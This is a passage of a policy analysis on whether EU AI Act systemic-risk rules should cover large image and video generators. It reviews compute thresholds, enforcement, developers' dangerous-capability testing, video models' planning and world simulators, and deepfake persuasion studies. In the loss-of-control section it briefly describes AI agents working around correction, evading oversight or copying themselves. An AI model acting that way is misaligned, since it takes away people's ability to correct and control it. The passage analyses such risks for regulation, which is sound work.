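| Registered end-users | The annex sets no number |

An image generator trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have used only a twentieth of the compute at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If it had 12,000 registered business customers in the EU, however, the Commission would presume that it has a high impact on the EU market. The Commission would still have to weigh all the criteria and adopt a decision before the generator counted as a model with systemic risk.

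Counting registered users may miss a generator with a very large audience if people download it and run it on their own computers, because few of them may be registered. The Commission could still consider the model's wider impact, but the evidence would be less straightforward.

It is unclear how far reach alone can justify designation. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, similarly considers risks, such as bias, that become important when many people use a model, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier. But Article 3(65) still requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could use that wording to challenge a designation based mainly on reach.

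*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues in detail that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model that does not work mainly with text and was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, because it could help with some stages of developing a biological threat. A similar case for a video generator would need evidence of a comparably serious capability or impact. The Commission has stated that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, which makes an interactive agent a more obvious candidate than a model that only generates clips.

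If the Commission designates a model, the duties begin when it informs the provider. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but needs objective, detailed and new reasons. Even after a successful rebuttal, the company planning the large video generator could face the same duties again if the generator became extremely popular and the Commission designated it.

### Enforcement so far

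Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and require providers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor. According to Mätzler, its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, included additional questions about the Article 55 duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but did not name them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and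 then impose a fine.

The safety questions have since focused on AI agents. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents.

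As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a provider notifying the Commission about an image or video generator or contesting its classification, or of the Commission designating one. Providers may still have notified the Commission, because they do not have to publish their notifications. Generators that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, possibly including Veo 2 and Veo 3, also have until August 2027 to comply.

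Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no official list appears to be available yet. Whether the list includes a large video generator could be the first real clue to how the Commission interprets "most advanced", though a model might also be missing because its provider never notified the Commission. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Such checks would matter especially for video generators, because outsiders can rarely estimate their compute.

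## Whether generators add to weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risk

Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must write scenarios for how their model could lead to each systemic risk, including CBRN weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. These scenarios are fairly easy to write for a language model, because it can explain laboratory methods, write software and act through tools. They are much harder to write for a pure generator, which makes only pictures or video and is not built on a chatbot. This difficulty does not apply to native image generation, because the underlying language model already has these abilities.

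For each risk, a pure generator may have no path to serious harm because it lacks the required capability, or only an indirect path, through helping someone build another system that has the capability. The evidence may also leave the question unsettled.

### What developers have tested

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports no evidence of significant CBRN, cyber or autonomy risk. OpenAI attributed these risks to models that interact with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decision-making, which it considered beyond the scope of a video tool. It based this argument on what the product does and reported no test to support it. The card also calls simulating the real world an important milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence. Both statements can be true, but the second is a good reason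 to check the first again for each new version.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports how well the company's filters blocked sexual content, violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion. It does not mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy, or explain why OpenAI left them out.

Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), which covers a pure video generator, reports little evidence of risk from self-replication, tool use or cyberattacks, and "limited domain specific capability" for CBRN weapons and explosives. It gives these results in one sentence and does not describe the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the evaluators tried. The company's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for Veo's successor, describes tests for harmful content. As first published in May, it has no results for dangerous capabilities, only a link to a safety report on the language model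 Gemini 3 Pro.

Using a language model's test results makes more sense for native image generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) relies on tests of the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, which did not reach any of the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But tests of text answers could miss whatever an image adds. OpenAI tested the images themselves for two image models released in 2026, as described in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

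| Model and date of card | CBRN weapons | Cyber offence | Autonomy or self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | No test: out of scope | No test: out of scope | No test: out of scope |
| Veo 3, May 2025 | Limited capability | Little evidence of risk | Little evidence of risk |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image, November 2025 | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Result for Gemini 3 Pro | Result for Gemini 3 Pro |
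| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Expert review of images | No test: cannot create and run code | No test: cannot create and run code |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | No result | No result | No result |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Below OpenAI's "High" level | Below OpenAI's "High" level | No test: cannot create and run code |

Video generators have the least published testing, even though they are more likely than image generators to have used over 10^25 FLOP. The case for their safety therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what such a model can do, although the limited testing doesn't mean that they are dangerous.

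It is also getting harder for outsiders to tell a pure generator from a native one. Google DeepMind describes the original Gemini Omni Flash as combining Gemini's intelligence with its media models, and trained it on text as well as audio, images and video. Yet version 1.1 looks like a pure generator, because it produces only video, in clips of 3 to 10 seconds, according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* page for developers. OpenAI does not state whether its newest image models share parameters with a language model. To argue that its generator lacks dangerous knowledge, a provider would have to disclose how it built the model.

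### CBRN weapons and technical knowledge

A language model adds to weapons risk by giving people technical knowledge they lack and correcting their mistakes when they ask follow-up questions. AI Safety Newsletter's *Google Releases Veo 3* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4, released in the same month as Veo 3, gave a clear advantage in trials testing whether it could help malicious actors acquire biological weapons.

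To provide similar help, a video clip would have to get the details right, including the materials, the quantities and the order of the steps. Training on footage rewards a model for making a laboratory look plausible, rather than for getting those details right. Even Gemini Omni Flash, which has Google's language technology behind it, handles detail badly. K-Dense's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), a company's assessment of the model on 35 scientific test cases, found that the clips often got the general concept right but rendered dense labels and equations as convincing gibberish, including the labels in a clip about the Krebs cycle, a chain of chemical reactions in cells.

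The best argument that video generators add to CBRN risk is probably that a video might teach what text cannot, such as how to carry out a delicate procedure by hand. The clip would have to show the correct movements, and a novice could not tell a correct demonstration from one that only looked convincing. It would also have to offer more than the real laboratory footage that anyone can already watch.

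Pure image and video generators do not seem to add to weapons, cyber or loss-of-control risk. A controlled trial could change that judgement if novices who watched generated clips performed a harmless laboratory procedure clearly better than novices who had only ordinary videos and a search engine.

Native image models come closer to adding to weapons risk. OpenAI prompted ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to check them. In a few cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with "High" biological capability.

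For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted question sets it normally gives language models. It told the model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer. The model stayed below the "High" level, but OpenAI kept the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A model can still produce a few worrying pictures without doing well across a whole set of questions.

The added risk from generated images may be small, since someone who can get dangerous instructions as an infographic could often get them from a chatbot as text. Images matter most if they get past filters designed for text. OpenAI wrote a separate biological safety policy for images, tested its monitoring model on 772 pictures, and found the model about as accurate as its text equivalent. It is still unclear how much native image output adds to the language model's CBRN risk. It would be more worrying if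 testers could regularly get information in images that the same company's chatbot refused to write.

### Cyber offence and working code

Language models contribute to cyberattacks by finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them and, when connected to tools, running that code and retrying when it fails. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind focuses on how much the model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack if someone built it into a larger AI system.

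A pure video generator has none of these abilities in a usable form. It returns a few seconds of footage, cannot run anything, and gets no feedback on whether its output worked. It therefore has no way to add to these risks, and it would take a fairly specific discovery to change that. One example would be finding that a generator could draw correct solutions to unfamiliar hacking problems with any language model disconnected. Another would be finding that a video model trained on screen recordings could reliably operate a computer through a second program that turned its predicted frames into clicks and keystrokes.

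The reasoning is less straightforward for native image models. In April 2026, OpenAI dismissed cyber risk from ChatGPT Images 2.0 because image models cannot "create and execute code" in a way that would let attacks scale. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model that draws dense text accurately can draw code, which a user can copy out of the picture and run. By September, OpenAI had stopped using the argument for cyber risk and tested Images 2.5 instead, though it still used the argument to rule out self-improvement. Testing was the better approach, and the result suggests that the model's cyber ability is limited for now.

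An intruder could also use generated faces to deceive people, for example to persuade an employee on a video call to reset a password. The generator's contribution is indirect, because people or other software still have to carry out the attack. It may also depend little on training compute. Google DeepMind found that Veo 3's deepfakes were worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools.

### Loss of control and the ability to plan

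People could lose control of an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acts on the world, and works around attempts to correct or stop it. Developers already use language models to build agents that can plan and act. A video generator stops once it has made a clip, but if training on video also teaches a model to plan, a developer could connect the model to a system that acts.

#### What video models can work out

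The strongest evidence that video generators can plan comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction for tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do, such as outlining objects, sorting numbers or sliding a circle through a maze. They analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks judged by eye and 7 measured more carefully. They suggest that a video model can reason by generating one frame after another, much as a language model reasons by writing out its steps.

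On five-by-five mazes, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 78% of the time for Veo 3, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced only five months earlier. That is fast progress, but counting the best of ten attempts is generous. If every maze were equally hard, 78% would correspond to a success rate of only about 14% for a single attempt:

1 − (1 − 0.14)^10 ≈ 0.78

The true single-attempt rate was probably higher, because some mazes are easier than others. Still, an agent acting in the real world often gets only one attempt, and if it had ten, it would need some way to recognise which attempt was right.

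Veo 3 also had clear limits. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape, it did worse than guessing. It could not plan how to move a sofa between rooms through a small door. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that such results understate what the model can do, because its performance depends heavily on the prompt. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points.

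A language model may have done some of the reasoning attributed to Veo. Google's service uses one to rewrite each prompt, and the researchers think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. When they tested another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone, so Veo itself seems to have contributed to the results on those tasks.

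Tests from 2026 support a cautious reading. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave nine video models 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot or driving a car through a maze. It multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules on the way, so a clip in which the car reaches the exit by driving through a wall scores poorly. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100. Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0.

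The researchers kept only kinds of task that at least one leading model had solved and at least one had failed in early trials, so these numbers do not mean that Seedance can solve half of all visual problems. Their automatic judge agreed with human preferences on only 73% of pairs of clips, so small differences between models mean little. Because the tasks take just 5 to 10 seconds of video, they do not test the long-term planning that matters most for loss of control.

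A separate experiment in the same study may be more informative. He and colleagues examined unfinished clips from four open models at several points as the models removed noise. Between steps 10 and 20, the visible solution changed from one wrong answer to another in 24.8% of cases, and from wrong to right in none. Early steps mostly determined the answer, and later steps made it look better. An agent that keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles has to detect when its plan is failing, and these models showed almost no sign of doing so.

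Video models are particularly weak at logic. In *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), human judges passed the best models on 61.25% of ordinary editing tasks but only 21.25% of logical reasoning tasks. A second model can partly compensate. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) found that video models could not work out logical problems from a standard prompt, but did much better when a model trained to write prompts turned each problem into explicit visual instructions. Gains were smaller when He and colleagues put the full solution into the prompt, because the video models often failed to carry it out on screen. In both experiments, the plan came from outside the video model.

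Targeted training can also improve the video model itself. The open model Wan2.2 scored 21.5 on VGI-Bench, and a version that other researchers trained further on a million synthetic examples scored 41.2. That gain is about as large as the gap between Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0. Most of the gain came from tasks resembling the new training data, where the score rose from 15.3 to 55.8. On unfamiliar tasks the score rose only from 29.2 to 35.4, and on tasks that depend on the order of events it fell. If planning ability comes mainly from well-chosen examples, total training compute will be a poor guide to which video models have it.

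A pure generator can therefore solve some short visual puzzles, but it has no lasting goals and no means of acting, and it rarely corrects itself. It currently could not cause loss of control on its own. That would change if a generator could reliably complete long tasks in unfamiliar settings, and notice and fix its own mistakes, without a language model planning for it.

#### World simulators and the agents that use them

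The more serious argument concerns simulators such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Nvidia's Cosmos, a family of video models for developing robots and self-driving cars. A developer could use an interactive simulator to train an agent as follows:

1. The simulator generates a scene, and the agent chooses an action.
2. The simulator generates what happens next, and the two repeat this many times.
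3. Another program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the agent to score higher.
4. The developer moves the agent to a real robot or another real task.

Practice in a simulator is cheaper and safer than practice with a real robot, and a better simulator allows more varied practice. Google DeepMind promotes a simpler version of this idea in its model cards for Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash, suggesting that generated video could speed up robotics research by providing synthetic training data.

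The benefit depends on whether the simulated world behaves like the real one. In one VGI-Bench clip, somebody tilts a laptop with a cup on its lid, and the cup stays where it is. A robot trained on such footage could learn that cups don't slide. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests video generators, including a version of Cosmos, on predicting how situations develop. Models can do well on structured timelines but remain unreliable when a task requires reading exact data. Wiedemer and colleagues had Veo 3 simulate skilled hand movements but did not test whether this would help a real robot.

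When a developer uses a simulator only for training, most of the risk is in the agent, which would keep its skills even if the developer deleted the simulator. Without an agent, the simulator just makes video. The Commission's counting rules are consistent with this, since if the agent is a general-purpose model, the compute spent on generating its private training data should count toward the agent's total. The simulator adds to risk indirectly, and regulators can address that risk by testing the agent.

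The division is less clear when the simulator remains part of the finished system. An agent could use it to preview several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. Or the generator could produce a video of a robot completing a task, and another program could translate the video into movements. Research cited by He and colleagues treats video generators as robot policies, the part of a system that decides what the robot does. In such a design the generator does some of the planning, and removing it would make the system less capable.

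Under the *Code of Practice*, signatories should consider other software into which their model may foreseeably be integrated. If a company promotes its simulator for training agents, that use is foreseeable, even if another company builds the agent. But little public testing is available. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed separate cards for its Gemini Robotics models but none for Genie.

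Even a very good simulator would mainly teach an agent how the physical world works. To evade oversight or copy itself to another computer, an agent would need other skills, which language-model agents are more likely to have. But Genie 4 already relies on Gemini models for some of its reasoning, so the whole system could have abilities that a pure video simulator lacks.

It is therefore unclear whether simulators inside agents add materially to loss-of-control risk. The most useful evidence would come from building the same agent with simulators of different quality, then testing each version on long, unfamiliar tasks in the real world. If better simulators made the agents much more capable of acting without human help, that would be a good reason to assess the simulators for this risk too. A compute threshold for simulators would make sense only if the agents' improvement also rose with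 the compute used to train the simulator.

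## Whether synthetic video could cause large-scale manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the specified systemic risk that best fits image and video generators. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies the term to models that help someone distort what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" believe or do, for example by deceiving them. A generator can help with this if it can make footage that people believe, even if it has no knowledge of chemistry or software.

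The Code's emphasis on "multi-turn interactions" still suits chatbots better than video generators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI was most persuasive in sustained text conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

However, synthetic video can deceive people. It might shift the views of millions of voters, or it might fool a few people who have only minutes to make a very important decision. Researchers have studied mass persuasion in many experiments, but they have only a few incidents to learn from about sudden deception in a crisis.

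### Video compared with text and audio

If video were unusually powerful at misleading people, a false story should deceive more of them as a video than as text. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* using deepfakes, in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. In autumn 2020, they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a Facebook-like feed of real news. Some participants' feeds also contained an invented scandal about the politician Elizabeth Warren, as video, audio or text.

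A deepfake video of Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of viewers, compared with 44% for fake audio and 42% for fake text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people think worse of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or an ordinary attack ad did.

Comparisons since 2020 don't show a consistent advantage for video, even though generators have improved enormously over that time. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, found only six studies that compared deepfakes with text or with text and photos. In two of them, deepfakes were no better than text at creating false memories, and in another two they were no more credible. In the remaining two, participants rated the deepfakes more credible and vivid.

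Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text, AI-generated still images and real videos presented in a false context in an experiment with 982 Americans. Only the real videos, which required no generator, were more effective than text, and only on one of the two topics, the war in Ukraine.

One of the few results suggesting that better production makes a fake more effective comes from an experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. In the experiment, 6% of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a higher-quality deepfake made with a paid service. But the deepfakes had a modest influence on political attitudes, and none for one of the two stories.

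Experts are more worried about video than these results suggest. In the survey for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), they gave video deepfakes the highest average threat rating, 6.19, compared with 5.57 for text. Viewers may be adapting, however. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, a meta-analysis of 33,801 participants found that scepticism toward visual misinformation has increased, while more recent studies report that people find AI-generated text more accurate and credible.

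#### Influence without belief

A fake video can also affect people who know that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe, then asked whether he was guilty on a scale from −3 to +3. The second of their three experiments had 275 participants, with these results:

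| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A video with the confession obscured by noise | −0.29 |
| The deepfake, after a warning that it was fake | 0.62 |
| The deepfake, with no warning | 2.14 |

The warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect. Some of the remaining effect may come from the set-up, since participants had to judge a fictional man with little other information. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) also found that warnings reduced the effect without eliminating it, in a study with 1,250 participants and a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run.

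How long this influence lasts matters for elections. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The clips showed moderate politicians making extreme statements. Participants mostly doubted them, yet thought less of the politicians after watching. Fact-checks did not repair the damage, but it had largely faded without them by the end of the week. The clips did not change participants' views on the issues themselves. A clip released just before a vote could still do harm, but that would fall short of a lasting change in what a population believes.

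### How well people recognise generated footage

Four recent studies asked people to distinguish real clips from generated ones:

| Study | Viewers | Source of the generated clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities* | 87 | Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE | 60% of all judgments correct |
| Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?* | 973 | Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 62.5% of all judgments correct |
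| Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 20 | Nine generators | 60.3% of judgments on generated clips correct |
| Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* | 40 | Veo 3.1 | 78.4% of all judgments correct |

Guessing would produce 50% in every study except that of Liang and colleagues, whose reviewers could also answer "uncertain". In the first three studies, people did only somewhat better than chance even though they knew to look for fakes, which someone scrolling through social media usually isn't doing. On the other hand, the Sarfraz, Xue and Liang teams all removed the sound, which might have revealed that some clips were fake.

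The averages combine very different results for different generators. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers took Veo 3 clips for real 57% of the time, compared with 64% for clips that were real. There were only six Veo clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts, as a propagandist would. Viewers recognized clips from LTX Video, an openly available model, as synthetic 79% of the time. LTX Video had animated a still picture while Veo worked from text alone, so Veo being more advanced may not fully explain the difference.

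Viewers in the study by Shi and colleagues probably scored higher because of the test conditions. They saw each clip twice, knew that half might be fake, and watched simple physical events, in which mistakes are easier to find. In one clip, juice pours from a dispenser but the level inside never falls. Eye tracking showed that viewers first watched the stream and looked more at the level only on the second viewing, so careful viewers who have time to replay a clip still have an advantage.

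People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they can spot fake videos. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted their scores fairly accurately on average, but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to others. Those who were overconfident about individual clips also said they were more willing to share them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people who spread fake videos may not be the ones who doubt their own judgment.

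Detection software doesn't currently make up for people's difficulty in spotting fakes. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on their clips, and on average these were barely better than chance for some generators and worse than chance for others. Newer detectors built on language models recognised 46% of the fakes in their original form, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated the effects of repeated sharing on social media.

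### How easily generators produce false news footage

Liang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether commercial generators will make false footage of a crisis. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, political events and other public emergencies. They then gave each generator the first frame of a clip with a written description and had it generate new footage from there, as a propagandist could do with any news photograph.

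The five commercial generators, which included Runway, Kling and Seedance 2.0, received up to 9,150 such requests and returned about 8,736 clips, or 95%, so their safety filters stopped at most one request in twenty. The prompts described real events and did not mention any intent to deceive, which left the filters little to detect besides the subject, but a competent propagandist would write prompts the same way.

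*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. But they consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories in conversation, so the same chatbot could correct a false claim in writing and then produce an image that supports it.

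### What has happened in elections

Synthetic media is now a routine part of politics. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) analyses 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, most often through fake video or audio. Some clips announced policies that did not exist. This count does not measure how many voters believed the content or changed their minds.

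Most synthetic images and videos probably reach few people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), a study of synthetic images, found that accounts with small followings posted most of them and that these images did little to shape online attention overall. Highly realistic fabricated images were rare but attracted more engagement than most other political categories. Realism seems to help a fake spread, although creators may also take more care over images of events already likely to attract attention.

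In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns paid to show voters synthetic footage. One ad, described in eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". The Wesleyan Media Project found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material, most of which carried no disclosure, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Dale Leal noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the ads' effect was still unknown in late October.

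Spending on AI-generated political ads suggests that audiences are scarcer than footage. The total in Walker (2026), *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, works out to roughly $600,000 per ad, if the spending total and the number of ads cover about the same ads. At Google's price for Veo 3.1, 30 seconds of footage costs about $6. Even if a campaign discards hundreds of attempts, the video is a tiny part of the budget, and most of the rest presumably buys an audience.

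An audience's trust can matter as much as money. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 campaign, in which researchers encouraged some participants to follow particular video creators. Following progressive-minded creators, with quizzes as an incentive, moved participants' policy views to the left. The creators were real people who had months to win over their audience. Someone could use a synthetic presenter in the same way, but it would still need followers who kept coming back.

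### Real footage that people dismiss as fake

Fakes can also do harm by giving people a reason to doubt genuine evidence. Researchers call the benefit this doubt gives a guilty politician the "liar's dividend". *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worried voters in the midterms would doubt genuine evidence as well as fall for fakes.

Experiments support the existence of this liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found across several studies that public figures can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. The claim worked less well when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report, which suggests that video still had some of its traditional credibility, at least in 2024.

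Partisanship makes it easier to deny that a real video is authentic. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to distinguish real political clips from deepfakes. In one real clip, Barack Obama, unaware that his microphone was on, hinted at a deal with Russia's president after the election. Half of Republicans believed the clip was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested something close to the liar's dividend by telling some participants that a genuine confession was a deepfake. In the experiment with the official, this false warning made people noticeably more likely to think the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without a warning, though on average they still leaned towards thinking the official guilty. Just reminding people that deepfakes exist lowered the rating to 1.49. In the third experiment, in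 which a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat, the false warning made no clear difference to either judgement.

Doubt about real footage is already common. Liang and colleagues report that real crisis footage was mistaken for generated footage in 22.8% of judgments. This weakens the case for a compute threshold based on manipulation, because a politician can dismiss a real video as generated as long as the public knows that good generators exist, and keeping the next model off the market would not change that.

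### Sudden deception in a crisis

The argument that synthetic video could cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on changing millions of people's minds. If two nuclear-armed states were close to war, a commander might believe a fake video of a missile strike on one of their cities, or of a president ordering an attack, and retaliate before anyone could establish that it was fake. In a financial crisis, a forged announcement that a large bank had failed could start a run on the bank, and the withdrawals might then cause it to fail.

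Even if people rarely believe synthetic videos on average, a single successful one could be enough to cause serious harm. The Code lists such "asymmetric impact", where a few events cause disproportionate harm, among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk.

Actual incidents have been much less dramatic. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake appeared to show Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. Clark and Lewandowsky call it a near miss, largely because the quality was too poor to fool many people. But Zelensky also publicly dismissed it, and he would have done the same with a better fake.

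Quality was less of an obstacle by March 2026, when a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv circulated after the first Israeli and US strikes on Iran. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared the video, as did hundreds of other accounts, and that tens of thousands of people watched it. It was one of hundreds of AI-generated clips on X during the conflict. The case shows that an experienced diplomat can fall for a fake that matches what people expect to see, but not that a government would act on one. Araud was no longer in office, and people need far less evidence to share a post than a government needs to launch a missile.

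Financial markets may be easier to disturb because traders and their software act within seconds. In May 2023, US share prices dipped for a few minutes after a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The fake was a still image made with 2023 technology, so this kind of disruption did not require a generator trained with anywhere near 10^25 FLOP.

#### How much verification helps

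In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) responds to the philosopher Regina Rini, who calls recordings "epistemic backstops". People are more careful about what they say happened because a recording could prove them wrong. In her view, deepfakes would weaken that check. Sorell replies that recordings were never the only check, and that a deepfake does not outweigh all other evidence. Its success also depends on good timing and on holding the attention of a fragmented audience.

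Sorell's reply seems strongest for military decisions. A real order to attack should arrive through an authenticated channel, not as a clip on social media. A real missile strike would also show up on radar, in satellite images and in phone calls from the city that was hit. A forger would have to fake several of these at once, and a video generator would help with only one of them.

The usual checks offer less protection where procedures are informal or people have little time. Soldiers cut off from their headquarters might believe a fake surrender message, and depositors can withdraw their money without anyone's authorisation. Public anger over a fake atrocity could also push leaders towards retaliation even if their own intelligence services knew the truth. Catastrophe is possible in this way, but it would take a convincing video, a plausible story, a tense situation and a failure of the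 usual checks.

### What a larger generator would add

For mass persuasion, more realism has a natural limit, because a fake can't look more real than real footage. The results from Liang and colleagues give a rough idea of how close the limit is:

| Source of the clip | Share of judgments that called it real | Deceived if 10,000 people watch |
|---|---|---|
| OmniWeaving, the generator whose clips viewers recognised most often | 19.5% | 1,950 |
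| Seedance 2.0, the one they recognised least often | 51.9% | 5,190 |
| Real footage, as the limit for a perfect generator | 71.9% | 7,190 |

With the same audience, the most convincing generator would deceive about 2.7 times as many people as the least convincing one, and a perfect generator would deceive only 39% more than that. An audience ten times as large would multiply the number deceived by ten, whichever generator made the clip. The generator comparisons are based on 20 reviewers' judgments about whether footage was generated, so they only approximate what the public would believe about an event. But audience size varies so widely that it matters more than realism whatever the exact figures. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes a similar point about mass persuasion in general: differences in exposure tend to be far larger than differences in how persuasive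 each exposure is.

A fake video's content also seems to affect whether viewers detect it more than its visual quality does. In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, only 21% of viewers identified a clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax as fake, while 89% identified a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. That difference of 68 percentage points is about twice the gap between the most and least recognisable generators in the study by Liang and colleagues. The Clinton and Trump fakes may also have differed in quality, but more sensational clips were generally easier to identify. A forger would probably gain more from a believable script than from a better model.

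It isn't clear that greater realism requires more compute, either. Viewers had the most trouble recognising clips from Seedance 2.0 and Kling as synthetic, and Epoch AI thought that the mid-2025 versions of both models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The training compute of Seedance 2.0 is unknown, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if the most deceptive generators do fall below the threshold, that would weaken the case for using it to identify this risk.

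The weak point of the saturation argument is its reliance on casual viewers. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that distortions and deepfake artifacts can reduce a video's credibility, and careful viewers still find such flaws, as the juice dispenser showed. If larger models make fewer physical mistakes, the people they newly deceive will mostly be those who look closely, such as journalists, fact-checkers and intelligence analysts. These people stop false reports from spreading during a crisis, so a small gain in realism could matter more in a crisis than in an election.

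A larger generator might also be able to fake corroborating footage. When a missile hits a city, dozens of people film it from different streets, and an analyst can check whether the buildings, smoke and weather match across the videos. To fake such a set of videos, a forger would need a model that keeps a whole scene consistent from every angle, which is roughly what the developers of world simulators are trying to build. A generator fast enough for live video calls, with a language model supplying the words, would also bring video much closer to the extended interactions that the Code emphasises, though much of the persuasive skill would come from the language model.

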